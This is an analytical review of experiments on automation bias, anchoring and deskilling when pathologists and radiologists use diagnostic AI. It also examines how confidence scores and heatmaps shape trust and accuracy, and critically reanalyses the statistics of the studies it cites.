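Suppose the AI gives a slide a 46% probability of high-grade dysplasia, 41% of carcinoma, 10% of low-grade dysplasia and 3% of no dysplasia. Its diagnosis is high-grade dysplasia, with a confidence score of 5%, the difference between the top two probabilities. If those were 90% and 6%, the score would be 84%. A pathologist could easily misread 5% as the chance that the diagnosis is right. The display also left out the second most likely grade, so the pathologist in this example would see "high-grade dysplasia, low confidence" without learning that the AI rated carcinoma almost as likely.

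Lubrano and colleagues tested the score on 128 slides from the same hospital, split at the median score into a high-confidence half and a low-confidence half. The AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 94.1% in the high-confidence half and 77.0% in the low-confidence half. The NPV for carcinoma was 100% and 92.0% respectively, so every carcinoma the network missed was in the low-confidence half. Scores also tended to be lower on slides where the two specialists had initially disagreed, so a low score often marks a slide that is hard for people too.

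### More carcinomas recognised

Of the 115 slides, 39 showed carcinoma, which makes 312 carcinoma readings by eight pathologists. The published percentages imply the counts in the table.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity for carcinoma | 82.7% | 88.8% |
| Carcinomas missed, of 312 readings | 54 | 35 |
| False diagnoses of carcinoma, of 608 readings | 36 | 32 |
| Agreement among the pathologists (kappa) | 0.616 | 0.736 |

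Kappa runs from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), and this version counts near misses as partial agreement. Pathologists can agree more with each other simply because they all rely on the same software. Here they also agreed more with the specialists' diagnoses, so at least some of the added agreement was on the correct diagnosis.

The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.029 suggests, because Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.058, just above the usual threshold, and would have better suited a study of possible harm. The paper's abstract also attributes higher accuracy for high-grade dysplasia to AI assistance, but the statistically significant comparison is with the AI working alone. With AI assistance, the pathologists' own accuracy for this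 grade rose only from 78.8% to 80.3%, and their sensitivity stayed at about 61%.

A larger trial with a similar design found a clearer benefit. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without a supervised tool, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without. These overall figures don't show whether the AI made any readings worse.

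### Counting the induced errors

The AI alone missed six of the 39 carcinomas.

| | Readings with AI | Carcinoma missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recognised the carcinoma (33 slides) | 264 | 16 |
| AI missed the carcinoma (6 slides) | 48 | 19 |
| All carcinomas | 312 | 35 |

(The paper's text gives 15 instead of 16 in the first row, which doesn't fit its total of 35.)

On the six slides that the AI got wrong, the pathologists still recognised the carcinoma in 29 of 48 readings, so they did not follow it blindly. In 14 of the 19 misses, the same pathologist had also missed the carcinoma without AI. The wrong AI diagnosis appears to have caused the remaining five misses, which occurred on four slides.

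With AI, the pathologists missed 19 fewer carcinomas. Since at least five readings got worse, at least 24 must have improved, or nearly five for every error the AI induced. A laboratory that cared only about the number of missed cancers would accept that tradeoff.

Chance may explain some of these five cases, though, because pathologists sometimes change their minds about a difficult slide without any AI. A comparison group that read the slides twice unaided would have shown how many such changes to expect. Some readings on the same six slides may also have changed from wrong to right. If at least five did, the wrong diagnoses caused no net harm even on those slides.

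Pathologists also missed carcinomas by rejecting correct AI advice. In the 16 misses where the AI had recognised the carcinoma, they called it high-grade dysplasia, usually despite a high confidence score. There were about three times as many of these misses as induced errors. Training that only taught pathologists to distrust the software could therefore cause more missed carcinomas than it prevented.

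Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also mention three high-grade dysplasias that the AI wrongly labelled as carcinoma, two with high confidence, and say the pathologists corrected all three. But the AI's published specificity implies six false carcinoma labels, and the pathologists using it still made about 32 false diagnoses of carcinoma. The three corrected cases are therefore poor evidence that pathologists reliably catch this kind of error.

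### Did the label or the heatmap mislead them?

The assisted display showed the diagnosis, the confidence score and the heatmap, and the unassisted display showed none of them, so the comparison can measure only their joint effect. A pathologist who missed a carcinoma may have accepted the displayed diagnosis of "low-grade dysplasia", or may have spent too long on the tissue the heatmap colored red and overlooked the invasive part. The pathologists could switch the heatmap off, but the published results don't separate readings by whether they did.

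Researchers could separate the effects by showing some readers only the diagnosis, some only the heatmap, some both and some neither. They would also need many more slides on which the AI was wrong, since six carcinomas are far too few to divide among four displays.

If the AI's diagnosis caused most of the induced errors, an anomaly detector might cause fewer. However, Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The test deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing mark can mislead readers even when the software offers no written diagnosis.

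### Who followed the wrong diagnosis

On the six slides that the AI got wrong, the head and neck specialists made less serious errors than the other pathologists. One specialist accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia. Another rejected its diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade. Both missed the carcinoma, but the patient's doctors would still have learned from their reports that the lesion was dangerous. A newly qualified pathologist and a community pathologist without this specialty accepted the AI's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia, which could have falsely reassured the doctors.

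The conclusion that less experienced pathologists rely too much on AI therefore rests on very few people in this study. Experiments in radiology, some of them larger, point the same way:

| Task | Less experienced readers | More experienced readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms with a wrong AI category: share rated correctly | Fell from 79.7% to 19.8% | Fell from 82.3% to 45.5% |
| Brain scans with a false AI finding: share rated unremarkable | Fell from 63.3% to 23.3% | Stayed at 63.3% |

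The mammography figures come from an experiment with 27 radiologists that Sánchez reviews. The AI was simulated and gave the wrong category in 12 of 40 test cases, a much higher error rate than radiologists would see in practice. The brain scan figures come from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested only nine readers. In a simulation with 20 breast imaging trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of following a wrong AI estimate were about 91% lower for advanced trainees than for beginners.

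Experience seems to help, but very experienced radiologists still lost nearly half their accuracy on the mammograms with wrong suggestions. It may help even less with the rare diseases that anomaly detectors are meant to find. A senior pathologist has seen thousands of cases of gastritis but perhaps only a few melanomas in the stomach, and so has less experience to draw on when deciding whether a low anomaly score is wrong.

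### A low score as a warning

All six carcinomas that the AI missed had low confidence scores, so the pathologists had a warning on the screen each time. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the non-specialists did not take it into account, but they infer this from the diagnoses. A pathologist may have noticed the warning, looked again and still found the AI's diagnosis convincing.

The AI helped little on low-confidence slides, where agreement with the specialists' diagnoses was 0.522 without AI and 0.533 with it. On high-confidence slides, agreement rose from 0.731 to 0.809. A laboratory could hide the AI's diagnosis when confidence is low and probably lose little of the benefit. This might have prevented all five induced errors. Lubrano and colleagues similarly suggest filtering out low-confidence slides or sending them for a second opinion. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues would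 keep the diagnosis and add a pop-up alert.

Neither approach has been tested with pathologists. The choice of threshold would matter a great deal, because a cut-off at the median would flag half of all slides, and pathologists would probably soon learn to dismiss the alerts. They might also trust the remaining, high-confidence diagnoses too readily. In an experiment on breast cancer decisions, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that participants agreed with the AI less often and took longer when it displayed low confidence, as its designers would hope. But displaying high confidence was associated with slightly worse performance, possibly because participants relied too much on an AI that was right only about 80% of the time.

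A warning may work better if it includes a reason. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that attributes uncertainty to particular features of a case. For one patient in a lung cancer dataset, the main source of uncertainty was the entry "smoker: yes", and an oncologist responded that doctors needed to know how much he smoked. In a small study with medical experts, such explanations improved the match between trust and accuracy more than an uncertainty score alone did.

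The laryngeal slides had problems that a pathologist could act on. In four of the six, the blade had cut the lining at a slant, which distorts its layers. One had crushed tissue, and one showed carcinoma beneath a normal surface. A warning that read "low confidence: slanted cut" would give the pathologist a reason to request deeper sections, but "low confidence" alone would leave them to find the problem themselves.

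An anomaly score comes without a measure of its reliability, but developers could add one fairly easily. The Berlin and Munich detector already averages the scores of ten altered copies of each patch, and a wide spread among those scores could serve as a warning. Lubrano and colleagues list this technique among the established ways to estimate uncertainty. It would not catch every miss. If all ten copies of a patch with a thin collagen band scored low, the detector would give no warning.

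### Training young pathologists

Before the experiment, the pathologists received a written guide and a video tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues judge that this was not enough for those with less experience. They recommend teaching the limitations of AI early, including how it can bias a doctor's judgement, and following young pathologists as they start to use it. France made an AI course mandatory in 2023, but according to the paper, the course did not yet specifically teach about over-reliance.

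The experiment can't show whether such teaching works. The researchers would have had to retest the same pathologists after training, and with so few misread carcinomas, the pathologists might have remembered the answers. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues instead call for a study that follows pathologists from the start of training into their first years of practice.

General teaching about AI may not be enough to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

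### Detection without AI after routine use

Trainees who always see an AI diagnosis may never learn to diagnose without it, and experienced doctors may lose skills they already have. The most direct evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

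Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less focused and less motivated without it.

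The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies in the second period, which was lower than the rate without AI in the first. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it fits the idea that something besides skill had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

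Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which makes a fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) unlikely. Less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while using the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after they stopped using it.

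Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided detection, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish result could reflect a temporary drop in attention that disappears when doctors stop using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes another study that found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use, but that study was done at a single centre by a team that included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, but it included only six people.

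A temporary drop would still matter for trials that alternate periods with and without AI, as CONFIDENT-B did. If the Utrecht pathologists searched lymph nodes less well in the fortnights without AI than they had before the trial, the comparison overstated the software's benefit. Articulate Pro avoided this problem by collecting its baseline cases before pathologists started using the AI.

The comparison with colonoscopy is limited because an endoscopist has to spot a polyp while the camera is moving, whereas a pathologist can return to a slide repeatedly. Grading a laryngeal biopsy also depends more on judgement than on search. Anomaly heatmaps are more like the polyp software than the laryngeal classifier is, because they too mainly show the user where to look. If pathologists lost any skill by using heatmaps, it would probably be the habit of searching uncoloured tissue.

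*Pathology in the artificial intelligence era*, a review, recommends that junior pathologists use AI for some cases, handle varied and complex ones independently, and review cases with experienced colleagues. A laboratory could keep the diagnoses from the independent cases and compare them over the years. These cases would then give junior pathologists practice and also provide the measurements of unaided performance that pathology lacks.

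## Automation bias and anchoring in estimates of tumour cell percentage

A pathologist can only accept or reject an AI diagnosis such as "high-grade dysplasia", but can shift a numerical estimate part of the way towards the AI's. To study such shifts, researchers at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in small images, first alone and then with a supervised model's estimate on the screen. The experts were more accurate on average with AI, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one that matched the AI's.

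### Twenty patches, read twice

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates from the H&E slide what percentage of the cells are tumour cells. If there are too few, DNA from healthy cells can hide a mutation. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. Overestimating the percentage may therefore lead to a false negative and the wrong treatment, while an underestimate usually does less harm.

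Tumour cell percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover, which makes it hard to judge by eye. If each tumour cell takes up four times as much space as an inflammatory cell, a patch half covered by each contains 20% tumour cells. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists estimate at a glance and often disagree.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 patches of breast and colorectal cancer, then repeated the task with AI after a two-week break. The patches came from public datasets with labels for individual cells, which gave the correct percentages. The AI was a real cell detector trained on only one of the datasets. It was very accurate on about half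 of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

In each round, half of the patches had a 10-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant, but practice may explain some of it, because everyone used the AI in the second round, on patches they had already seen. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues avoided this problem in the laryngeal experiment by randomising which reading came first.

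### Thirty-eight negative consultations

In a negative consultation, wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the experiment, treated an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of the 25% line. Suppose a patch contains 20% tumour cells and the reader first estimates 20%. If the AI estimates 40% and the reader then settles on 30%, that is a negative consultation. A move from 24% to 26% would also count, but a move from 30% to 70% would not, because both numbers are above the line.

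The 28 readers made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, the reader's estimate moved across the cutoff to the same side as the AI's, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The rate of negative consultations is therefore 38 in 560, or 6.8%.

By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance, but it shows why a laboratory shouldn't assume that a smaller average error means better decisions about which samples to test.

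The denominator of 560 includes every estimate for which the AI was on the correct side of the cutoff and so could not have caused a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues don't report how often it was on the wrong side. If that happened on five of the 20 patches, readers would have seen wrong advice 140 times and abandoned a correct judgement to follow it in 27% of those cases. The researchers note that 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% in a 2012 review of other medical specialties. This is weak support, because such rates depend on how often the advice in each study was wrong.

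Each patch also had 28 readings, so as few as two badly misjudged patches could account for all 38 negative consultations. The rate might be quite different with another 20 patches.

Some readers would probably have switched from a correct estimate to an incorrect one even without AI. Their unaided estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average, so a reader who correctly chose 20% one day could well choose 30% two weeks later. Like the laryngeal experiment, this study had no comparison group that read everything twice unaided, so the 7% may include ordinary inconsistency as well as automation bias.

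### Larger errors under the countdown, but not more of them

Readers had 19 negative consultations in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

The number of negative consultations can stay the same while the errors grow, because a reader who has crossed the 25% line can still move further in the wrong direction. Rosbach and colleagues found that in negative consultations, readers moved on average 58% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 65% of the way with it. Suppose a patch contains 20% tumour cells, the reader's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 60%. The reader would end at about 43% without the countdown and 46% with it. Each case counts as one negative consultation, although the second error is about 3 percentage points larger.

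The greater shift alone would make the errors about 12% larger, but they were 43% larger. Chance may account for the rest of the increase, since each average comes from only 19 cases with widely varying errors. The researchers did not test the difference, but a simple comparison of the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.19. The finding that time pressure makes these errors worse is therefore tentative.

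It is also unclear how well a countdown represents a busy laboratory, where pressure comes from the number of waiting cases. A pathologist there can spend longer on difficult slides and hurry through easy ones.

### Weight of advice

Researchers who study advice often measure how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a reader first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and 1 means the reader adopted it completely. If the reader had moved away from the advice and settled on 30%, the weight would be −0.5.

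A weight of 0.5 is best when the reader and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. One estimate will often be too high when the other is too low, so averaging them cancels some of the error. The typical error of the average is about 29% smaller than that of either estimate. If one source is more accurate, it should get more weight. For unrelated errors with typical sizes *r* for the reader and *a* for the AI, the best weight for the AI is *r*² ÷ (*r*² + *a*²). An AI whose errors are typically twice as large as the reader's should get a weight of 0.2.

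People usually give advice less weight than this reasoning recommends. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 17,296 people and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Doctors may be more receptive to software. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), British general practitioners estimated the risk of bowel cancer in hypothetical patients. On average, they gave equal weight to a validated risk calculator and their own judgement.

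Anchoring occurs when a number influences a judgement more than the information in it justifies. In the classic experiments, the number was irrelevant to the question, so it should have had a weight of 0. An AI estimate of tumour cell percentage is relevant, and a weight of 0.5 may be sensible. The same weight would be anchoring on a patch where the pathologist could see that the AI had mistaken inflammatory cells for tumour.

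### Did the readers anchor?

Rosbach and colleagues used regression to find the combination of the reader's first estimate and the AI's estimate that best predicted the final one.

| Estimates included | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the reader | 0.26 | 0.74 |
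| AI further from the truth than the reader | 0.64 | 0.30 |

They interpret the overall result as moderate anchoring, partly because people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. But the AI was closer to the truth than the reader's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so giving the two roughly equal weight was reasonable.

The last row is better evidence of a problem, because it shows readers moving towards numbers that were worse than their own. They could not know for certain which numbers were worse, so even an ideal reader would sometimes have followed them. The much higher weight in the row above suggests that readers could often tell good advice from bad.

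Even these weights are uncertain, because the first estimates were two weeks old, whereas people in most advice experiments revise an estimate they have just made. Suppose a patch contains 50% tumour cells, a reader first estimates 40% and the AI estimates 52%. If the reader looks again without seeing the AI's estimate and chooses 48%, the formula gives a weight of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, for advice the reader never saw. A second estimate tends to move closer to the AI's whenever the second estimate and the AI's are both closer to the truth than the first was.

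This could also explain some of the countdown's effect. Hurried first estimates were less accurate, so they would predict the second estimates less well even if readers paid no more attention to the AI.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the AI estimate by showing readers different estimates for the same patch, for example 30% to half of them and 60% to the other half. Any consistent difference between the groups would have to come from the estimate. The Ingolstadt researchers could not make this comparison because they used a real model, which makes realistic errors but gives every reader the same estimate.

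### Experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues used a second regression to relate reliance on the AI to experience and confidence. They measured reliance as the distance between the first and final estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the weight of advice whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's.

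| Factor | Change in reliance | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step up in experience | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| Each extra point of confidence without AI | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| Each extra point of confidence with AI | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

Experience had four levels, from under 5 years to over 15, and readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate. For a reader who rated their confidence 3 both times, the model predicts a reliance of 0.61 with under 5 years of experience and 0.43 with over 15. Only two readers had under 5 years of experience, so the 0.61 is especially uncertain.

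Experienced readers may have trusted the AI less, or they may have been more consistent between the two rounds. The reliance measure ignores the direction of a change, so inconsistency can also raise it. If a reader moves from 40% to 30%, away from the AI's estimate of 60%, the weight of advice is −0.5, but the reliance measure is 0.25. The regression also doesn't show whether relying less on the AI made experienced readers more accurate, since they may have rejected good advice along with bad.

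The result for confidence with AI is hard to interpret for a different reason. Confident readers may follow the AI more, or readers may become confident because their final estimate is close to the AI's. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

If a patch contains 25% tumour cells, a reader who estimates 40% and then sees an AI estimate of 42% has little reason to look again. The researchers call this false confirmation and treat it as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The count of negative consultations excludes these cases because the reader's first estimate was already wrong.

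In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in data from the same 28 readers, so their study is a further analysis, not a replication. They selected cases where the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than 5 percentage points. They then compared cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with those where it was further away.

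| | AI close to the reader's first estimate | AI further away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of AI estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence with AI | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The difference in confidence is consistent with false reassurance. However, some patches may look clearer than others to both people and software, and readers might have felt more confident about those even without AI. Comparing each reader's confidence on the same patch in the two rounds would help settle this. The difference in weights is less convincing, because regression can't easily separate the influence of two numbers that are nearly the same.

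*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some support from radiology. Residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output, and those who changed their confidence but not their classification mostly cited greater trust in the AI. The study describes this as possible "passive reassurance".

It is usually sensible to feel more confident when a second opinion agrees, because two independent readers are unlikely to make the same mistake. This confidence becomes a problem when the readers' errors have a common cause. For instance, a patch crowded with large inflammatory cells might lead both a pathologist and a cell detector to overestimate the tumour cell percentage.

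Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure weakened confirmation bias. They base this on how strongly the distance between a reader's first estimate and the AI's predicted the distance between the reader's final estimate and the AI's. The slope of this relationship fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. But the same slopes would appear if readers always gave the AI a weight of 0.35 without the countdown and 0.44 with it. The change may therefore mean only that hurried readers gave the AI more weight, whether or not it agreed with them.

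### Planted errors in mammography

The mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews seems to show a far larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists ten practice cases with only correct suggestions before introducing wrong ones. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, which was little better than inexperienced readers did with wrong suggestions. The moderately experienced group averaged 5.4 years of experience and the very experienced group 15.2, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the very experienced group had only five members.

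Much of the gap between these results and the 7% in Ingolstadt is due to different denominators. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy separately for cases with wrong suggestions, which made up 30% of the test. A fall of about 60 percentage points on those cases equals 18% of all readings for inexperienced radiologists, and the same calculation gives 11% for very experienced ones. Even these figures are probably too high. The radiologists never read the mammograms unaided, so the fall was measured from their accuracy with correct suggestions, which may have been higher than their accuracy alone.

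The practice cases may also have taught the radiologists to trust the suggestions. Researchers can plant errors in images that people would normally get right, while a real model may tend to fail on images that are difficult for people too. Planted errors can show that wrong advice can mislead experts, but how often it does so in practice depends on the errors that a real model makes.

The benefit of experience is also less certain than this experiment suggests. In the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists made incorrect diagnoses 72% of the time when they consulted incorrect suggestions. Errors did not differ significantly with their experience in the task.

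### From tumour percentages to anomaly scores

In Ingolstadt, the AI and the reader estimated the same quantity, so the reader could average the two estimates. Pathologists don't rate how anomalous a slide is on a scale from 0 to 1, so they have no estimate of their own to average with a slide anomaly score. They have to turn the score into a decision, such as whether to order IHC, and may misread it as a probability. The stomach slide in the earlier example had tumour in 2% of its patches and a slide anomaly score of 0.23. A pathologist who read this score as a 23% chance of disease would be too easily reassured. To measure anchoring on these scores, researchers could ask pathologists, before and after they see a slide's score, how likely the slide is to need further tests.

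The concept of a negative consultation, in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, is easier to apply to anomaly scores. For example, a pathologist might plan to order IHC for a few odd cells that are in fact melanoma, then drop the plan after seeing a low score. Laboratories could count such cases if pathologists recorded their plans before seeing the score.

False confirmation may be the greater danger, because anomaly detectors tend to miss conditions that look ordinary, and pathologists can miss those too. If a pathologist overlooks the thin collagen band in a colon biopsy, a low anomaly score seems to confirm that nothing unusual is there. The diagnosis doesn't change, so a laboratory that reviews only changed diagnoses would never notice. Researchers could test for this by including such biopsies in an experiment and checking whether pathologists who see the low score spend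 less time on them or order fewer stains.

The Ingolstadt results may also apply to heatmaps, because the readers saw more than a number. The display Rosbach and colleagues describe also showed an example of a tumour cell and of a non-tumour cell, and readers could switch on coloured dots marking every cell the AI had detected. The analyses don't separate the effect of the number from that of the dots. The dots also allow a more specific check than a heatmap, because a reader can see when the AI has marked a lymphocyte as a tumour cell but can't see which feature of the tissue raised the score of a coloured region.

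Evidence from radiology is mixed on whether an overlay protects readers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, accuracy generally fell when readers saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment with manipulated cases in which explanations such as heatmaps cut junior radiologists' rate of biased decisions from 41.7% to 20.0%.

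An overlay can also draw attention away from unmarked tissue. In the eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, breast-screening readers looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had not flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Hiding the score until the pathologist has made a diagnosis would reduce anchoring, but if the laboratory sorts its queue by score, a pathologist who knows this can tell that the first slides scored high and the last ones low. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image abnormal when triage has concentrated the cancers in one reading list. Similarly, a pathologist might order a stain for odd cells on the first slide in the queue but not for the same cells on the last.

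## What heatmaps show and whether pathologists trust them

Two heatmaps can look identical but mean different things, depending on how the software calculated the colours. In interviews in England, pathologists generally welcomed tools that highlight regions, but most cared more about proven accuracy than about explanations. Most experiments on how heatmaps affect diagnosis come from radiology, where the maps often raised doctors' trust without making their diagnoses more accurate.

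### Three maps in the same colours

Suppose a patch of a stomach biopsy appears red on the screen. The colour could come from any of three calculations.

| Map | What the software calculates | What red means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly map | How far each patch departs from ordinary tissue | This patch looks unusual |
| Attention map | How much weight each patch gets when the model combines them | The model gave this patch a lot of weight |
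| Relevance map | How much each pixel or small area contributed to the score for one diagnosis | This spot raised the score for that diagnosis |

The Berlin and Munich detector produces an anomaly map coloured by the same patch scores that determine the slide score. Pathologists can therefore see which patches raised the slide score, but a melanoma, a tissue fold and a badly stained area could all appear in the same red.

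Attention maps come from classifiers that learn from whole slides, each with a single label. The model converts every patch into a list of numbers, gives each patch a weight, and bases its diagnosis on the weighted average of these lists. The laryngeal experiment used an attention map. *SCALE* (2026) points out that such maps mainly show where the evidence is concentrated, without revealing which tissue features drive the decision.

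An attention map may not show which diagnosis the evidence supports. Suppose a slide has three patches, and the model classifies the slide as cancerous if their weighted evidence adds up to more than zero.

| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence for cancer | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +0.6, so the model predicts cancer. Patch A is the reddest on the map even though it counted against cancer, and the diagnosis came from patch B.

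After the model produces an output, the software works backwards from it to calculate a relevance map. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. This technique divides the output among the units in the previous layer of the network, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. In the map, red pixels support a diagnosis of cancer and blue pixels count against it. Another common technique, Grad-CAM, uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the network's internal features. Its maps are coarser because it works from a late layer of the network, where each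 value covers a larger area of the image.

The colour scale matters too. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales each slide's scores to run from 0 to 1 before colouring them, so the highest-scoring patch is always fully red. Even if all the scores were between 0.0009 and 0.0011, the map would use the whole range of colours. An anomaly map scaled this way would show bright red on every normal biopsy. A fixed scale avoids this problem and lets pathologists compare slides.

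### Why a convincing map can be wrong

A heatmap can colour a tumour even when the model has not recognised it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, explains that a map can overlap with a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way the software processed it, without reflecting the evidence the model used. On H&E slides, for example, many tumours are dark and crowded with nuclei, so a technique that tends to colour such areas would produce convincing maps for almost any model.

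*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) cites evidence that post hoc heatmaps can be independent of the trained model or its training data, in which case they can't explain what the model learned. The paper also describes attention maps as unfaithful to how models reach their decisions.

A more direct test is to change the slide and run the model again. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* does this with HIPPO, a method that modifies the patches that make up a slide. In models trained to detect breast cancer metastases, the attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. The tests also showed that the models could miss small tumours and that non-tumour tissue could cause wrong predictions. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention-based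 methods fail tests of both sufficiency (whether the highlighted patches alone support the prediction) and necessity (whether the prediction depends on them).

An anomaly map does better on necessity, because the slide score is an average of the highest patch scores. In the earlier example of a slide with 20 tumour patches among 1,000, removing those patches would lower the slide score from 0.23 to 0.05. The map is therefore faithful to the score, but the score can still be wrong about disease. If the detector gives high scores to tissue folds, the map will highlight them even though they are not disease.

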